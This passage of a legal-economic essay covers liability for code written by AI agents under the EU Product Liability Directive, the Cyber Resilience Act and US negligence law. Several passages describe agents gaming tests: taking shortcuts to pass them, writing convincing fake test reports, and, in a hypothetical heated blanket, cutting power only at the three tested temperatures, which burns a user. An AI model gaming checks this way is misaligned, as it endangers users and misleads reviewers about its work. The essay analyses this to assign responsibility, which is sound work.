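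Paying only for accepted results doesn't prevent bad submissions if failed attempts carry no penalty. curl's bounty rewarded only confirmed vulnerabilities, yet it still attracted a flood of bad reports, because senders had almost nothing to lose by submitting a false one. A firm that paid an agent's supplier for each change that passed its tests would also pay for changes in which the agent took shortcuts to pass. Catalini and colleagues expect suppliers to sell outcomes and insure them. This would work better if suppliers had to cover losses from faults that appeared later.

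Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to which packages their agents use, much as Spotify pays musicians. In their model, if all of a project's income depends on use, each person who uses it through an agent would have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user for new projects to keep appearing at the old rate. The payments would help replace lost income, but popular projects would still receive bad pull requests.

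Requiring evidence with each change shifts more of the checking work to the person who submits it. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, has a bot that closes pull requests without proof of testing. But an agent can easily write a convincing test report, so test results from the project's own server are better evidence. At curl, nobody spends time on a pull request until it has passed all 200 automatic checks, and Chiang reports that pull requests have not been a problem there. The project has to run its own copy of the checks, or a contributor can remove them, as happened at Uptime Kuma. Some checks should also stay hidden from the agent.

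Software can also help maintainers decide which submissions need more evidence. Dao and colleagues used features such as a change's size and file types to predict which agent pull requests would need the most discussion. The fifth ranked highest by these predictions contained 69% of the pull requests that did. The predictions were less accurate on projects the model had not seen, and a rule based on size would penalise large changes that a project needs. Asking the author of a large change for a written plan first would be safer than rejecting the change automatically. A maintainer can read a plan in a few minutes, and Dao and colleagues found that agents were less likely to abandon a pull request after feedback if the pull request included a plan.

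## Who is liable for defects: the EU Product Liability Directive and the alternatives

A firm can charge its own teams for the faults they let through, but a customer harmed by one needs a legal claim. From 9 December 2026, people in the European Union should have a stronger claim under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for certain harms from defective products, however careful they were, and it counts software as a product. Under the old rules, from 1985, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

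The Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, which the EU corrected in May.) The Directive helps a user injured by faulty software much more than it helps a business that loses money.

### Which losses the Directive covers

Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Some examples:

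| What the faulty software does | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Charges nothing for delivery, so the shop loses money | No | Purely financial loss, and the shop is a business |
| Stops a checkout for six hours | No | Purely financial loss |
| Shows a customer's address to strangers | No | A privacy breach, which falls under data protection law |
| Deletes a firm's database | No | Data used for work |
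| Erases family photos that have no backup | Yes | Private data |
| Starts a fire that burns someone and destroys a laptop used at home and at work | Yes | Injury, and property not used only for work |
| Starts a fire that destroys a machine used only for work | No | Property used only for work |

A financial loss counts only if it follows from one of the covered harms. Someone who burns a hand can claim lost wages, but a customer who pays too much for delivery has no claim. The recitals (explanatory notes) in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) confirm that "pure economic loss" does not trigger liability by itself. The orders that Amazon lost in March would therefore fall outside the Directive, whoever wrote the code.

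A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, so a program can be useless without being defective. If a fault is dangerous, it makes no difference whether the agent took a shortcut or made an honest mistake. The victim therefore doesn't have to show which of the two happened, something researchers often can't determine.

Security flaws can also be defects. If an attacker uses one to cause a covered harm, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim.

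### Who has to pay

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or sells it under their own name. A firm therefore can't escape liability by showing that an AI agent or a contractor wrote the code. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither in the EU, the victim can claim from the company that stores and dispatches the product.

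Firms that never sell their software may also be liable. The Directive counts someone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and it covers products that a business puts into service without selling. If a warehouse operator used an agent to write control software for its conveyor belt and the belt injured a visitor, the operator could be liable as the manufacturer. Januschewsky, who builds tools with Claude Code, reasons that tools used only in-house fall outside the new rules because they are not on the market, but that may be too optimistic.

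The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its recitals, contributing to such software or publishing it in an open repository does not normally count as supplying a product. A volunteer who maintains a library is therefore not liable under the Directive, and neither is a job seeker who sends it a careless pull request. If a company builds the library into a product it sells, the company is liable for the library's defects and cannot claim against the volunteer under the Directive.

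The directive can cover software even if it is free. A business that gives away an app in exchange for users' personal data is acting commercially, unless it uses the data only to improve the app's security or compatibility. Januschewsky suspects that offering a free tool on a company's website would also count as commercial activity.

### How a victim can prove a defect

A victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That would be very hard for someone who has never seen the code, so once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. For agent-written code, this could include the agent's logs, the tests the agent could see and the record of who approved the change. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

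The Directive also tells courts to presume some facts unless the manufacturer disproves them:

| What the victim shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose the required evidence | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | Defect |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | Causal link |
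| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The last rule could matter most for AI. According to the recitals, a victim can rely on it without explaining how an AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove.

A manufacturer has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so some firms may be tempted to delete their agents' logs. This could easily backfire, because without the logs a court may be more willing to find that the victim faces excessive difficulty, and the firm may lack the evidence to rebut the presumption.

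### Updates, old code and time limits

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability if they show that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They lose this defence when the defect comes from software under their control, and they keep control as long as they can supply updates. If an agent adds a dangerous fault in an update three years after the sale, the manufacturer is liable for the harm the fault causes.

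The same applies if the manufacturer fails to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim negligently failed to install an available update.

The law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules. The recitals limit this to substantial changes, such as those that create a new hazard, so a routine patch to a thermostat sold in 2024 would probably leave it under the old rules.

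Victims have three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A latent defect could therefore lead to a claim long after the developer who approved the code has left.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not the firm's own, so showing that the code passed the firm's tests would not be enough. This defence may become harder to use as AI reviewers improve, because a firm can hardly argue that a certain kind of fault is impossible to discover if a $3 review reliably finds it.

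### Many countries are late

The Directive applies through national law, which each member state has to adopt by 9 December 2026. Many will miss the deadline. In August, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken early steps, and five with no known progress, including Spain and Greece.

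*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law implementing the directive on 8 October and that the law applies from 9 December. Austria published a draft in October, but Januschewsky found on 4 December that its government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

In a country that misses the deadline for putting the Directive into national law, a victim generally can't sue a private company under the Directive alone. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. For a while, it could therefore be easier to claim compensation in Munich than in Vienna for the same injury.

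National laws will still differ in some ways after every member state has implemented the Directive. The Directive lets states drop the defence for undiscoverable defects, and Finland's draft does so. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden use a lower threshold for deciding that proof is too difficult. The Directive does not clearly permit this, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

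### A heated blanket with a hidden shortcut

Suppose a German company starts selling a heated blanket in January 2027. Its software must cut the power whenever the temperature is above 45°C. The company's tests check readings of 46, 50 and 60°C, and the AI agent that writes the software makes it cut the power only at those three readings. Every test passes and a reviewer approves the change. One night the sensor reads 48°C, the power stays on, and the blanket burns a sleeping user.

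The company is almost certainly liable. The blanket obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, so the court would presume a defect, and burns are a typical result of overheating. Showing that its reviewer was careful or that the agent acted unexpectedly would not help the company. It also could not rely on a clause in the blanket's terms of sale, because the Directive forbids contracts that limit a company's liability towards the injured person.

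It is much less clear whether the agent's vendor is also liable. The victim could try two arguments.

The first is that the vendor made a defective component, because the agent's code is now part of the blanket. A contractor who supplied the same software would probably count as a component maker. But the vendor can reply that it only supplied a tool, which the blanket company used to write the software. It can also point to a recital that excludes "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product. The recital may not defeat the claim, because the code caused the damage by running inside the blanket, and the Directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible".

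The vendor would have another defence, because a component maker is not liable if the fault is due to the design of the finished product or to the instructions it received. This argument would be strong if the blanket company wrote only "make these tests pass" in its request, but weak if it asked for the power to be cut at every temperature above 45°C.

The second argument is that the agent itself is a defective product. The Directive's recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers and cover software used over the internet. The victim does not have to be the vendor's customer, but would still have to show that the agent lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. A high rate of shortcuts in tests would be useful evidence. Under the Directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

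The vendor would probably argue that a professional is supposed to check an agent's work. But courts also consider foreseeable use, which can include foreseeable carelessness, and there is so much evidence of people merging agent code with little or no review that the vendor would struggle to call it unforeseeable. If a court found the agent defective, the blanket company's poor review would not reduce what the vendor owes the victim.

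The relevant date is also uncertain, because the vendor may have launched the agent in 2025 and replaced its model several times since. A court would have to decide whether the version that wrote the code was a new product, a substantial modification or just an update to an old product.

If both companies are liable, the victim can claim the whole sum from either. If the blanket company pays €50,000, national law governs any attempt to recover part of it from the vendor. The ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person, so a contract that capped the vendor's liability at a year's fees of €4,000 could leave the blanket company with at least €46,000 of the loss.

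The Directive explicitly allows one such agreement, in which a manufacturer waives its right to recover such losses from a small software company whose software it uses. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that Germany's draft left this rule out because the government thought ordinary contract law already allowed such waivers.

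No court has yet ruled on any of these questions under the new law. Nicolas expects that judges will have to decide when software faults justify compensation at all.

### The Cyber Resilience Act: reports and repairs

The Product Liability Directive compensates victims after harm occurs, but does not itself require anyone to supply updates. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to deal with security flaws even if no one has been harmed. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

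According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must, counting from that moment, send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a repair or other protective measure becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due within a month.

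These duties cover few of the faults that agents leave behind. A flaw that nobody is exploiting does not require a report, and attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws. Other faults, such as a wrong delivery charge, are not security flaws.

The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements, which cover how manufacturers design, develop and maintain their products, apply from 11 December 2027. A software developer quoted in Tsai's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects the duty to provide free security updates to last at least five years and to restart whenever someone buys the app. A firm that uses agents to produce more software would then have more software to keep secure.

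The two laws are also linked. If a manufacturer breaks a mandatory security rule and someone suffers the kind of harm the rule was meant to prevent, a court applying the Directive would presume the product was defective.

### US law: negligence, warranty and financial loss

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Directive. State laws also make sellers liable for injuries from defective products even when they are not at fault, but courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Victims therefore often rely on negligence, and must prove that a firm's failure to take reasonable care caused their harm.

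Under the economic loss rule, negligence claims usually fail if the only harm is financial. In *East River Steamship* (1986), a maritime case, the US Supreme Court refused to let ship operators recover in tort (the law of civil wrongs) for turbines that had damaged only themselves. The Court reasoned that a commercial buyer can protect itself through its contract. The rule's scope and exceptions vary by state, but a business that loses sales because of faulty software must normally rely on its contract with the supplier.

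A buyer may recover little under the contract. US commercial law gives buyers of goods an implied warranty that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, and courts have often applied it to packaged software. Its application to software that customers use online is less clear. A seller can disclaim the warranty with a sufficiently prominent notice, and can generally exclude liability for knock-on losses such as missed sales. Courts are much less willing to enforce such an exclusion when a consumer product injures someone.

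Software vendors commonly use these freedoms in business contracts to cap damages and make the customer responsible for checking the results. AI agents outside programming raise the same issue. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses from its AI agent, and that the EU Directive would not cover lost money either.

A firm's insurer may not pay for harm caused by a defect. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. A firm whose policy includes such a clause could have to pay for an injury itself, and a small firm might go bankrupt before the victim received anything. Reed Smith advises companies to check their policies for exclusions before the Directive takes effect.

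### The Hand test and skipped review

US courts sometimes decide what counts as reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. When a precaution lowers that probability without eliminating it, the fair comparison is between *B* and the expected loss the precaution prevents.

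In the worked example, 15 extra minutes of review cost $28, including repairs, and prevent $45 of expected loss. A firm that skipped this review would fail the Hand test. The team bears only a fifth of the loss, which gives it an incentive to skip the review. The test would correct that incentive if the victim can sue, because it includes everyone's losses.

The test also applies to automated checks. With the example's figures, a second AI review pays for itself if it raises the share of faults caught by about three percentage points. A firm that skipped a review known to do better than that could be negligent, even if it had a good reason not to spend more of its developers' time.

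Showing that other firms also skip review would not be a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radio receivers missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

The formula is harder to apply in court than in theory because nobody has measured some of its inputs for agent code. A judge or jury also knows that the harm happened, so they can easily overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand.

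Even a perfectly applied Hand test leaves some losses with customers. In the worked example, the longer review still leaves an expected loss of $30 per change. A firm that does this review has taken reasonable care, so it owes nothing for the faults that remain. If agents let it go from 1,000 changes a year to 2,000, its customers' expected losses rise from $30,000 to $60,000, and the firm pays for none of the increase. Under strict liability, it would pay for all of the increase and would have to consider whether the extra changes were worth making.

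### Moving the loss to whoever can prevent it

The seller of the finished software usually has the most control over which faults reach customers. It decides how long people spend on review, which tests the agent can see and how many customers get a change at once. The Directive already makes sellers pay for physical injuries. Lawmakers could give them a similar reason to prevent costly outages and billing errors by also making them strictly liable for customers' direct financial losses and barring them from removing that liability by contract.

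Vendors should probably bear some of the cost too. The large differences between models in SWE-Marathon suggest that vendors can reduce how often their agents take shortcuts. But a vendor doesn't know whether its customer is building a chart or a checkout page, and can't make the customer review the code. It would be reasonable to let sellers recover part of a loss from the vendor when the logs show that the agent ignored clear instructions, even if the vendor's terms exclude this.

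The main objection is that financial losses can spread almost without limit. An outage at a cloud provider can stop thousands of businesses, each with its own customers, while a fire damages one building. No insurer could easily cover all those claims. Customers can also limit their own losses by keeping backups or a second supplier, and they would have less reason to if they could always recover the full amount. Many business customers might prefer a cheaper product with less protection, and small software companies might leave the market.

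These are good reasons not to make liability unlimited. A cap would answer some of them, but a low one would remove much of the incentive to check. Suppose, as before, that 99 of every 100 harmful faults cost $500 and the hundredth costs $450,500. With a cap of $50,000 per fault, the seller would bear only about 20% of the total loss:

(99 × $500 + $50,000) / (99 × $500 + $450,500) ≈ 0.20

At that share, the longer review does not pay for itself. The cap would have to be about $260,000 for the share to reach 62%, the point at which the review does pay for itself. A large company could probably insure against that much liability. A one-person business might not, especially if its insurer excludes harm from AI, so lawmakers would have to choose between exempting small sellers and leaving their customers with more of the risk.
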